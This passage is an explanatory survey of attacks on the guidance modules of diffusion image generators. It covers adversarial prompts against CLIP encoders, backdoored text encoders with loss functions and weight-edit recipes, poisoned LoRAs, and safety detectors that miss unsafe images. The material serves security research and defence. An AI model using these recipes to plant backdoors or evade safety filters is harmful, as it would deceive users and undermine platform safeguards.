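# Attacks on the guidance modules of diffusion image generators, and the proposed safeguards

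## What steers a diffusion image generator besides the main model?

A diffusion image generator makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image are well-known families. According to the University of Virginia's *image generation guide* (2026), the main alternative is the autoregressive generator, which produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text.

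The main model in a diffusion image generator is the denoiser, a large neural network that estimates the noise in a partly generated image. Without further instruction, it produces a plausible image of an arbitrary subject. A *guidance module* is any component outside the denoiser that influences which image it produces. Some guidance modules are *conditioning components*, which turn a prompt, a reference image or a layout into input for the denoiser. Others are *evaluators* (classifiers, reward models, verifiers and safety detectors), which score images.

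Most guidance modules are neural networks, often trained and published by someone other than the denoiser's developer. An attacker can fool such a network with a crafted input or corrupt it through its training data. A well-meaning developer can also optimise so hard for the network's score that the score becomes meaningless. Where each module connects to the generator explains why these failures change the final image.

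### The sampling loop

Training starts from clean images. The developer takes an image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The number αₜ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step number t rises, so xₜ is almost pure noise when t is large. The denoiser receives xₜ and t and learns to predict the noise ε. Generation runs in the opposite direction, as Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*. The program starts with pure random noise. In each pass of the *sampling loop*, the denoiser predicts the noise in the current image, and a short formula uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner image. The loop repeats until t reaches zero. Early passes settle the broad composition and later ones fill in detail. Most generators run the loop on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and then a decoder turns the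 result into pixels.

Current generators use flow matching, a close relative of this recipe. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, describe it for Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2.1. The noisy image is a straight-line mixture of clean image and noise, and the network predicts the "velocity" ε − x₀ instead of ε alone. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show that simple linear formulas convert one kind of prediction into the other, so the same guidance methods apply to both. Much of the research on attacks used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model. The measured results may not carry over to newer generators, but those generators still have the points where guidance modules attach.

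Two quantities inside the loop come up constantly. The first is the *score*, ∇ log p(xₜ): the gradient of the log probability of the noisy image. It holds one number for every value in the image, and together these numbers give the direction in which a small change makes the image more probable fastest. The denoiser's noise prediction is an estimate of the score in disguise, since dividing the prediction by −√(1 − αₜ) gives the score. Removing noise therefore amounts to climbing towards more probable images. (Confusingly, an evaluator also outputs a "score" in the everyday sense, a single number for how good or how safe an image is.)

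The *denoised estimate* is the model's guess, partway through the loop, of what the finished image will look like. It comes from solving the mixing formula for x₀, with the predicted noise ε̂ in place of the true noise:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

By Tweedie's formula, an ideal denoiser's guess is the average of all the clean images that could have produced xₜ once noise was added, each weighted by its probability. Early in the loop, many images fit, so the average is blurry. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) notes that common kinds of image also dominate the average, so the estimate drifts towards common features and away from rare ones.

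### The identity behind guidance

Suppose the user wants an image that meets some condition y, such as a class label or a caption. Bayes' rule gives p(xₜ | y) = p(xₜ) · p(y | xₜ) / p(y). Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to xₜ. The term p(y) does not contain xₜ and drops out, which leaves

∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The conditional score equals the unconditional score plus the gradient of the log probability of y given xₜ. The unconditional score keeps the picture realistic, and the added gradient pulls it towards the request. Nobody can compute that gradient exactly in practice, because p(y | xₜ) depends on every clean image that could have produced xₜ. Existing methods differ in what they substitute for the gradient.

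**Classifier guidance** uses a classifier to steer the generator. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a classifier on images with added noise so that it worked at every stage of the loop. At each step, they steered the image by adding the classifier's gradient multiplied by a scale s. On their ImageNet model without class labels, raising s from 1 to 10 increased precision, the share of outputs that resemble real images, from 0.56 to 0.76. Recall, which measures how much of the real variety the outputs cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. These results come from an early model, but the trade-off between fidelity and diversity is general.

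**Classifier-free guidance** does without the classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single denoiser and, for a random fraction of the training examples, replaced the condition with a blank. Lai and colleagues give 10% as the typical fraction. The network thereby learns both the conditional and the unconditional prediction. During generation it runs with the prompt and again with the blank, and the program combines the results:

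ε̃ = ε(xₜ, blank) + ω · [ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ, blank)]

*A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) notes that the prompt has no effect when ω is 0, and that the formula returns the ordinary conditional prediction when ω is 1. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. Ho and Salimans write the weight as w, which equals ω − 1, so published settings are not always comparable. The bracketed term replaces the classifier's gradient, because rearranging the identity shows that the gradient of log p(y | xₜ) equals the conditional score minus the unconditional one.

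Classifier-free guidance gives attackers no outside classifier to fool, but it makes the output depend more on the component that encodes y. The program multiplies the whole difference between the prompted and blank predictions by ω, which also amplifies any error in the encoding.

The third method, **training-free guidance**, uses an off-the-shelf network. Ordinary classifiers and detectors learned from clean images and give poor directions on noisy ones. Bansal and colleagues got round this by feeding such a network f the denoised estimate instead of xₜ:

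ε̃ = ε(xₜ) + s(t) · ∇ℓ(y, f(x̂₀))

Here ℓ is a loss that measures how far the network's output is from the target, and the gradient is again with respect to xₜ. They used this method to steer an early version of Stable Diffusion with CLIP (a network that maps images and texts to comparable vectors), a segmentation network, a face recogniser and an object detector, without retraining any of them. So nearly any published image network can become a guidance module. This takes more computation, because the gradient has to pass back through the evaluator and the denoiser at each step.

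The shortcut also loses accuracy. Suppose xₜ could still become either a cat or a dog. The exact guidance term would average the evaluator's results over sharp cats and sharp dogs. The shortcut applies the evaluator once, to a blurred average of the two, which is a kind of image the evaluator was not trained on. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the shortcut does not approximate the exact term. The paper instead explains that the shortcut works as optimisation because, under certain smoothness conditions, each step lowers the loss, though this does not establish that the picture improves.

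### One request, module by module

A user might type "a bicycle leaning against a brick wall" and supply two images: a photograph whose colours the result should share and a line sketch showing where the bicycle should stand. The user might also have downloaded a small add-on for a watercolour style.

The **text encoder** turns each word or word fragment of the prompt into a vector called an embedding, often after a language model has rewritten the prompt in more detail. The denoiser receives the prompt only as these embeddings. Developers usually use a *frozen encoder*, a pretrained network that they don't train further. Early Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 adds T5, a language model, while FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2.1 use large language models as their encoders.

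An experiment by Abdulrahman and colleagues suggests how much the text encoder affects the image. They used prompts that imply details without naming them, such as a cherry tree in winter, which should have bare branches. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, having a large language model rewrite these prompts raised the share of requirements the images met from 37.7% to 50.8%. The team then froze the denoiser and trained only the text encoder to make the plain prompt work like the rewritten one, which recovered 41% of the gain. The altered encoder also worked, without retraining, in two larger generators that share the same base encoder. Their purpose was benign, but the result is also worrying because a changed encoder can add content that the prompt never mentioned, and can do so in other generators too.

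The reference photograph goes to an **image-prompt adapter**. In *IP-Adapter* (2023), Ye, Zhang and colleagues describe a widely used design. A frozen CLIP image encoder compresses the photograph into a single vector, and a small trained network expands this into four vectors of the same size as the text embeddings. The denoiser already has cross-attention layers, which mix the text embeddings into the image. IP-Adapter places a second set beside them for the photograph and adds the two outputs together:

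output = attention(image so far, text) + attention(image so far, photograph)

The adapter has about 22 million parameters and leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged. Because the image and text outputs are added together, the photograph can influence the result even when it conflicts with the prompt. If the image encoder misinterprets the photograph, the wrong features enter the denoiser despite a correct encoding of the text.

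The sketch has to be supplied separately because text specifies what should appear but not where, as *Text2Thermal* (2026) observes in its account of **ControlNet**. Zhang and colleagues introduced ControlNet in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023). They lock the denoiser, make a trainable copy of part of it, and give the copy the layout image as extra input. In Stable Diffusion, the copy covers the first half and the middle of the network, and its features join those of the original before the second half begins, according to *Layout-to-Image Generation with Localized Descriptions using ControlNet with Cross-Attention Control* (2024). The connecting layers start with all their weights at zero, so at the first training step the combined network computes exactly what the original did. The copy's influence grows as training continues. The added features are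 not restricted to layout, though, and a user who compares the denoiser's file with the official release will find no changes, whatever the ControlNet does, because the denoiser stays locked.

The watercolour add-on is a **LoRA**, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu and colleagues devised the technique for language models in *LoRA* (2021). They leave a weight matrix W₀ frozen and learn a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

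W = W₀ + BA

A rank-8 correction to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix takes 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so people can share LoRAs as files of a couple of hundred megabytes. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation, for a popular software library that runs such pipelines, explains how to load a LoRA into the denoiser and the text encoder, scale its strength, and fuse it permanently into the original weights. A LoRA is a borderline case of a guidance module because it arrives as a separate file but changes the main model's weights once loaded. After fusion, there is no separate part left to inspect or remove.

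The text encoder and the adapter's image encoder each run once before sampling begins, and the denoiser uses their outputs at every step. The ControlNet runs at every step because it, like the denoiser, processes the current noisy image. If the pipeline uses classifier guidance or training-free guidance, an evaluator also contributes a gradient during sampling.

After the loop ends and the decoder produces pixels, a **verifier** may check the result against the request. The verifier could be a vision-language model that answers questions such as "Is there a bicycle?" and "Does it touch the wall?" The pipeline can then discard an image that fails, or make several and keep the one with the highest score. Abdulrahman and colleagues used a model of this type as the judge for the percentages above, so those figures also came from a network.

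A **safety detector** checks for forbidden content such as nudity. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the open-source detector NudeNet for nudity and CLIP for other categories. A detector can block a finished image, but this paper uses the detector's score while the image is still forming, which makes the detector a *safety function*.

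The **reward model** has usually finished its work long before the user types anything. People compare pairs of images made for the same prompt, and a network r learns to assign scores that reproduce their choices. In the standard formula, which Lai and colleagues set out, the probability that people prefer image A to image B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The developer then fine-tunes the denoiser to get higher rewards, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The reward model can then be deleted, but its influence, including its mistakes, remains in the denoiser's weights. An audit of the components that run during generation would miss the deleted model. Diffusion-DPO skips the reward model and trains the denoiser directly on the comparisons, so the comparison data have the same influence.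 Reward models are usually used in training, but some pipelines use one during generation to supply a gradient or rank finished candidates.

### Adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network produces a wrong output. Simple arithmetic explains how such small changes can have large effects.

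A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 values, each between 0 and 1. A very simple evaluator might multiply each value by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and add up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each value that has a positive weight by 8/255, about 0.031, and lower each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change is invisible on its own and raises the score by only about 0.00003, but together the changes raise it by about 25 (786,432 × 0.001 × 8/255, ignoring the few values that were already at 0 or 1 and cannot move further).

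If the evaluator converts its score into a probability with the same S-shaped formula as the reward model, this shift takes an image that started at a score of −12 from a probability of about 0.000006 to about 0.999997. Random noise of the same strength typically changes the score by only about 0.03, because roughly half of the changes raise it and half lower it. A network can therefore handle noisy photographs well and still be highly vulnerable to an attacker.

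Real networks are nonlinear, but near any given image they behave roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. An attacker who has a copy of the network can compute that gradient. The same method works on an encoder, which outputs a vector instead of a score. The attacker picks a target vector and uses closeness to it as the score to raise. Prompts are harder to attack this way because a word can't be changed by a small fraction.

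Guidance by an evaluator uses the same gradient. Ho and Salimans observed that classifier-guided sampling can be viewed as a gradient-based attack on the classifier, which was among their reasons for removing the classifier. An *adversarial gradient* is a direction of change that improves an evaluator's score without making the intended change in the picture. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) uses the name more broadly, for the whole classifier term, whether or not it is helpful.

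Adversarial examples change a network's input without changing the network. In *poisoning*, the attacker changes the network itself by planting altered examples in its training data. For instance, mismatched captions in a collection of web images could shift what an encoder associates with a word.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual word in the prompt or a small mark on a reference image. The model behaves normally on every other input, so testing it with ordinary prompts will reveal nothing wrong. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning a dataset that someone else will train on, but this requires some access and some luck. An attacker who publishes a LoRA or ControlNet for others to download needs neither, because the publisher controlled all of its training.

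## Who could tamper with a guidance module, and how is success measured?

The publisher of a downloaded LoRA knows more about the system than other attackers do and can change more of it. A published success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacker the experiment assumed.

### What each attacker knows and controls

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the target network, including its weights. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows next to nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the results. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "grey-box" for anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, use the term more narrowly, for an attacker who can read the half-finished images inside the sampling loop but not the weights.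 Two "grey-box" results can therefore involve attackers with quite different access. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, trace this kind of confusion to separate research communities, each with its own vocabulary and benchmarks.

An ordinary user controls only the prompt and any uploaded image. Against a hosted service, the user has to work by trial and error, but recent black-box methods typically fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. Users may also know more about the model than the service discloses, because many frozen encoders are public. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that searches for a prompt whose CLIP embedding differs as much as possible from the original prompt's. The search needs a copy of the encoder but not the denoiser.

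A third party can plant an input, such as an altered reference photograph, for an innocent user to find and submit. This attacker has to know or guess which encoder will process the image, and cannot control the rest of the request. The attack's success can depend heavily on the user's instruction. In *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026) hid a faint copy of a car-maker's logo in images and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash edit them. The logo appeared in 45% of the results when the instruction was to add a car, but in only 3% when it was to add a laptop.

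*Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied LoRAs on Civitai and Liblib, two sites where people share add-ons. A malicious uploader knows every detail of their own module but cannot predict which base model a downloader will use, or which other LoRAs the downloader will merge with it. The platforms check preview images and descriptions and look for copies of popular add-ons, but they lack tools to find malicious behaviour in the weights.

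*DiffusionHijack* (2026) assumes an attacker who gets code into the victim's installation, for example by publishing a counterfeit software package, and then controls the random numbers that generation starts from. This attacker needs no access to the weights, the training data or the prompt.

A contributor of training data influences a model that someone else will train. The contributor doesn't need to know the model's weights, which may not exist yet, but can't be sure that the altered examples will survive filtering. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) notes that pictures with mismatched captions are easier to filter out than "clean-label" examples, in which the caption still fits the picture. An attacker can also alter the training data indirectly by corrupting the model that writes the captions. If the developer collects human preferences, the contributor can instead vote for the wrong image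 or supply the images that others compare.

An insider with access to an evaluator can change its weights, or just the threshold above which it blocks an image. Outsiders can know as much as the insider about an open-source detector such as NudeNet, but the insider can also alter the copy that the service runs. If the service also uses this copy to monitor its own safety, the monitoring could miss the effects of the change.

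The same failure can happen without an attacker. A developer who optimises images for an evaluator's score follows the same gradient as a white-box attacker, and may accidentally produce a meaningless pattern that raises the score. NIST's taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so an organisation that planned its defences from the taxonomy alone would miss this case.

### What the attacker wants

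The most studied goal is to produce unsafe images from harmless-looking requests. The requester may be an attacker trying to get past a filter, or a victim who asked for something innocent. In a presentation for NIST, Vassilev calls the first kind of attack "misuse" and classes attacks that cause incorrect output as "integrity violations". A filter on finished images could help in both situations, whereas a warning about suspicious downloads helps only innocent users.

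Biased depictions are harder to notice. Chen and colleagues consider a LoRA that puts a political figure's face into heroic scenes, and Sun and colleagues consider brand logos. A generator may draw a well-known logo without interference, so a single picture doesn't prove tampering, and the evidence has to come from how often the logo appears.

Other attackers want one fixed image to appear whatever the user asks for, as in *DiffusionHijack*. Some just want to ruin the output, and Truong and colleagues list lower quality, distorted objects and missing objects among the possible effects. They also describe an attack on a provider's reputation, in which someone plants a backdoor that produces violent or sensitive images, waits until the model is popular, and then publishes the trigger. Unlike most attackers, this one wants the backdoor to become public eventually.

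### How researchers count successes

An *attack success rate* depends on what counts as a success. When the attack aims for a fixed target image, researchers commonly use a similarity threshold. They turn the output and the target into vectors with a frozen encoder, and count a success if the cosine of the angle between the vectors exceeds some value. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Lowering the threshold raises the success rate without improving the attack. A high similarity between CLIP vectors may also mean only that two different pictures share a subject.

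Measuring biased depictions requires a baseline. Sun and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to judge whether the hidden pattern had appeared in the edited image, and compared the results with edits of clean images. At one cue strength, Gemini's rate exceeded the baseline by an average of 46.7 percentage points, counting only images whose cue the volunteers had missed beforehand. With GPT-5.1 as the editor, the average rate was 30.8%, but that figure includes images whose cue the volunteers had noticed and has no baseline subtracted, so the two results can't be used to judge which editor is more vulnerable.

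Measured success also depends on the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a comparison of two attacks on a language model that used the best of 392 answers to each prompt for one attack and a single answer for the other. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Repeated attempts can inflate success rates for diffusion generators in the same way, because they start from fresh random noise and produce a different picture each time.

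*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that small samples add statistical uncertainty. If 50 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 6%, at a 95% confidence level.

### How far to trust the detectors

Researchers usually use automatic detectors to decide whether an image is unsafe. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, while "NSFW" ("not safe for work") detectors may also cover violence or horror. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) tested two NSFW detectors on images from three older versions of Stable Diffusion. On the 1,992 images whose labels two human annotators agreed on, Stable Diffusion's own safety checker was right 80.22% of the time, and a detector called MHSC 74.30%. Both did worse than a program that called every image safe, which would have scored 85% because only 295 of the images were unsafe.

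It is more useful to report two rates separately: *sensitivity*, the share of unsafe images that the detector catches, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of safe images that it wrongly flags. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), another study of older models, found that Stable Diffusion's checker flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked unsafe, partly because it mainly looks for sexual content. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) examined false positives by running three detectors on artistic nudes, all of which it counted as safe. The detector with the fewest false positives was more permissive towards nudity but no better at telling art from pornography.

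Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula that connects these errors to the published number:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that an attack really produces an unsafe image 10% of the time, and that the detector has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 images, 100 are unsafe and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 safe ones. The paper then reports 135 successes, or 13.5%, and a third of them are false alarms. With the same detector, other true rates give these results:

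| True rate | Reported rate | False alarms among flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |

The distortion is worst when attacks rarely succeed, as should be the case with a good safeguard. For this reason, *RISE* (2026), which tested recent generators including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, switched to full manual review when the starting success rate was below 10%.

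A researcher who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate by subtracting the false-positive rate from the reported rate, then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. In the example, (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives 10%. But this works only if the error rates stay the same across experiments, and often they don't. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the average reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

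Attacks on images can change a detector's error rate. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025), a study of attacks through reference images, found that NudeNet often missed body parts in low-quality pictures. Giving the reference image more weight could bring the output closer to the forbidden content but also lower its quality. NudeNet then detected less nudity, which made the generator look safer than it was. Stable Diffusion's checker tended to pass unsafe images that contained complex scenes.

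### Asking other models, or people

Many researchers now ask a vision-language model whether a picture shows, for example, violence. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared NudeNet, CLIP, MHSC and a vision-language model against human labels, and chose the vision-language model for its accuracy and flexibility. The detectors also had different criteria for NSFW content, which explains some of their disagreements with the human labels.

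Researchers can also let several judges vote. If each of three judges wrongly flags 5% of safe images, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will wrongly flag only about 0.7%. If they all make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 5%. Judges that share an encoder or learned from similar data will probably fall between these two rates, so the number of judges alone is a poor guide to a panel's accuracy.

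Human raters avoid this problem but disagree with one another. In *RISE*, three members of the research team, given minimal guidance, labelled 433 images from DALL·E 3. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement), was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hate. The two annotators in *Image-Perfect Imperfections* agreed more, with a kappa of 0.633, but that study then discarded the images they disagreed about. This removed the hardest cases from the detectors' data, so their accuracy in practice may be lower than the published figures.

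The automatic judges also make evaluation circular, because a judge is often the same kind of network as the one under attack, and sometimes the same network. Early versions of Stable Diffusion encode prompts with CLIP, and their safety checker compares image and text embeddings. An input that exploits a flaw in such embeddings could fool both the generator and its judge. The same problem affects defences. If a safeguard steers images towards a low NudeNet score, and NudeNet then counts the unsafe images, a good result could mean that the images are safer or that NudeNet misclassifies them.

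Na and colleagues used NudeNet both in their safety function and to score the finished images. They also checked the images with a separate detector, and their method still outperformed the others, although the two detectors disagreed in places. For violence, they compared GPT-4o's safety scores with those of an open-source classifier, Q16, across many models and settings, and found a correlation of 0.943. This supports the ranking of methods but is weaker evidence about the absolute rate of unsafe images, because two evaluators can rank methods identically while both miss the same unsafe images.

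### Incidents outside laboratories

There appears to be no public record of an attacker using a tampered guidance module to change the images an unsuspecting user generates. Chen and colleagues tested their poisoned LoRAs on Civitai and Liblib, and neither platform detected them, but this was a research exercise that they reported to the platforms.

The closest criminal case involved stolen data. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*, Ryan Kramer posted a program in early 2024 that purported to create AI art. It contained a malicious file that gave him access to a Disney employee's computer and led to the theft of about 1.1 terabytes of company data. At least two other people downloaded the file. 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* connects the case to ComfyUI, a popular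 interface for Stable Diffusion. 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* reports that the hackers presented themselves as opponents of AI art. The case shows that people will install unvetted add-ons for image generators and that criminals take advantage of this.

Similar attacks have occurred on model-sharing sites. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were language models carrying malware or hidden instructions. A backdoor trained into an image module's weights contains no such code, so a malware scan would not find it. Image pipelines have also had conventional security holes. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code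 Safeguard*, reports that flaws in the widely used diffusers library allowed a crafted model repository to run code on the machine that loaded it. Hugging Face fixed them in May 2026.

Artists are deliberately poisoning training images outside laboratories. Nightshade alters a picture so that it harms models trained on it, and its companion Glaze makes an artist's style harder to imitate. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* reports more than 8.8 million combined downloads of the two tools and announces LightShed, a method that can get around both. Nightshade's developer told Scientific American that hundreds of thousands of people had downloaded and begun using it. Downloads do not show that the tools have made any commercial generator worse.

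Attacks on other kinds of classifier suggest that real attackers may not use gradients. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple methods such as cropping and blurring rather than optimisation.

Few people have looked for backdoors in shared image modules, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) collected descriptions of 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hosting platform. Of the 13,224 with detailed training records, 22 (0.2%) had a combination of training choices that would suit a backdoor. Those choices also have innocent uses, such as teaching a model to draw a particular person. More than three quarters of the LoRAs had no detailed record to check, and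 a publisher hiding a backdoor could leave the record out.

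## How can the text encoder be made to misread a prompt?

An attacker can corrupt the embeddings passed to the denoiser by changing either the prompt or the text encoder. These attacks require different kinds of access, and a defence against one may have no effect on the other.

### Why the denoiser cannot correct the error

At every step of the sampling loop, the denoiser computes ε(xₜ, t, E(prompt)), where E is the text encoder. The denoiser receives only the embedding, not the prompt itself. If two prompts a and b have identical embeddings, E(a) = E(b), the denoiser makes the same predictions for both and turns the same starting noise into the same picture. An attacker who gives "a bicycle leaning against a brick wall" the embedding of "a bowl of fruit" will therefore get a picture of fruit. The embedding doesn't look faulty, because it correctly encodes a different sentence.

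In practice the match is only approximate, and traces of the original request can survive, although classifier-free guidance amplifies the error.

### Altering the prompt

An early attack on text-to-image generators needed 10,000 queries to find one adversarial prompt. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, asked whether an attacker could find one without any queries. They targeted Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model, and searched using only its public CLIP text encoder.

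The attacker may append one extra "word" of up to five characters. If τ(x) is the embedding of the original prompt x, the attacker looks for the altered prompt x′ that solves

minimise over x′: cos(τ(x), τ(x′))

This untargeted version pushes the embedding as far as possible from its starting direction, and the attacker can't choose where it ends up.

The targeted version removes one chosen thing from the picture, such as the bicycle but not the wall. The attacker first writes several sentences that mention the bicycle, and a copy of each with the bicycle left out. Subtracting the embeddings of each pair gives a difference vector dᵢ, which records how mentioning the bicycle changes the embedding. Some dimensions rise in one pair and fall in the next. Others move the same way in nearly every pair, and Zhuang and colleagues call these "steerable key dimensions". Formally, dimension j qualifies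 if

|Σᵢ sign(dᵢⱼ)| > εn

where n is the number of pairs and ε is a threshold just below 1. A mask I holds a 1 for each qualifying dimension and a 0 for every other, and the search becomes

minimise over x′: cos(τ(x) ⊙ I, τ(x′) ⊙ I)

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The attack now counts only changes in the dimensions that seem to carry the bicycle.

The team tried three search methods: a greedy search for the most damaging characters, a gradient method, and a genetic algorithm that mutates a population of candidate strings and keeps the best. They used 20 prompts with 10 images each and measured the CLIP score, the cosine between the embeddings of a text and an image. They compared the images with the original prompt for the untargeted attack, and with the thing to be removed for the targeted attack. In both cases, a lower score means a more successful attack.

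| Attack | No change | Random characters | Greedy | Gradient | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.277 | 0.271 | 0.255 | 0.226 | 0.203 |
| Targeted | 0.229 | 0.223 | 0.204 | 0.189 | 0.186 |

Random characters have little effect, so the damage comes from the search for adversarial characters rather than from clutter in the prompt. The evaluation also used CLIP, but it compared the image with the clean text and never processed the adversarial characters, so the result is less circular than it might look.

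One test prompt described a black bicycle against a brick wall. The attack replaced the bicycle with something like the robot from the film *WALL-E*. The researchers wondered whether the added characters had simply combined with the word "wall", so they tried the obvious spellings by hand. These scored between 0.285 and 0.297, close to the clean prompt's 0.293 and well above the attack's 0.217, so a person reading the prompt could not have guessed which string would work.

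The evidence for the targeted version is weaker. Its formula has no term that keeps the other dimensions fixed, and its score measures only whether the unwanted object is gone. Only example pictures show that the brick wall survives. The extra characters are visible gibberish, so this method suits someone who writes the prompt themselves or controls a tool that edits prompts out of the user's sight.

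### Altering the encoder

The second route is a backdoor in the text encoder, which can be almost impossible to see from the prompt. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) describes an attacker who downloads a public text encoder, trains a backdoor into it and republishes it, perhaps at an address that resembles the original. In most of the paper's experiments, the trigger was a character from another alphabet that looks the same as a Latin letter, but emojis and ordinary words can also work. A prompt-improvement tool could insert the trigger, or a user could copy it along with someone else's prompt.

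The training uses two copies of the encoder. The teacher E stays clean and frozen. The student Ẽ starts out identical, and the attacker trains it to minimise

L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

L_utility = average of d(E(w), Ẽ(w)) over ordinary captions w

L_backdoor = average of d(E(y), Ẽ(v with trigger)) over captions v

Here d is the negative cosine similarity, so a lower value means closer embeddings, and y is a text that the attacker chooses. The utility term keeps the student's embeddings of ordinary captions close to the teacher's. The backdoor term trains the student to give a triggered caption the embedding that the teacher gives to y. The weight β sets the trade-off between preserving ordinary behaviour and strengthening the backdoor. The attack needs only a collection of English captions, not images or CLIP's original training data. Installing one backdoor took less than two minutes.

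Two kinds of attack differ in their choice of y. In a target prompt attack, y is one fixed sentence, so the trigger overrides the user's whole prompt. In a target attribute attack, y is the user's caption with the triggered word replaced by an attribute, such as a visual style. The rest of the scene remains, so a user could easily mistake the result for a quirk of the model.

Struppek and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and mostly reported embedding similarities, because they doubted that a single success rate could describe such varied outputs. Their attack still worked with 32 backdoors in one encoder. It sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the image, and it did not reliably change the appearance of celebrities.

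Later replications do give success rates. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong et al., 2026) reports 98% for whole-prompt replacement on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 90% on Stable Diffusion XL, both older models. *TWIST* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) reports 91% and 79% when the attack replaced one object with another, but 0% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The 0% probably reflects the training recipe rather than a more resistant encoder, since the attack proposed in *TWIST* succeeded 98% of the time on the same model.

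TWIST needs no training captions at all. It edits one weight matrix W inside the encoder by adding the product of two vectors, which changes the layer's output for an input k to

W′k = Wk + (v · k) u

If v is nearly perpendicular to k, the product v · k is close to zero and the layer behaves as before. The attacker picks v to line up with the trigger's representation, and u to push the output towards the target's. The edit took 25 seconds and succeeded 91% of the time on average over five targets. People do install encoders from strangers. Li and colleagues found that the three most popular on Civitai had about 115,000, 64,000 and 18,000 downloads.

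An encoder backdoor can only produce images that the denoiser can generate from some text, so it fails if the denoiser never learned the target concept. It also cannot force one exact image. Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, overcame this second limit by splitting the backdoor between the encoder and the denoiser. The encoder maps the trigger to a marked embedding, and the denoiser generates a preset image when given an embedding with that mark. They designed each half to have no effect when paired with a clean version of the other component, so a platform that tests uploads one at a time could pass both.

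### Does the encoder keep its ordinary quality?

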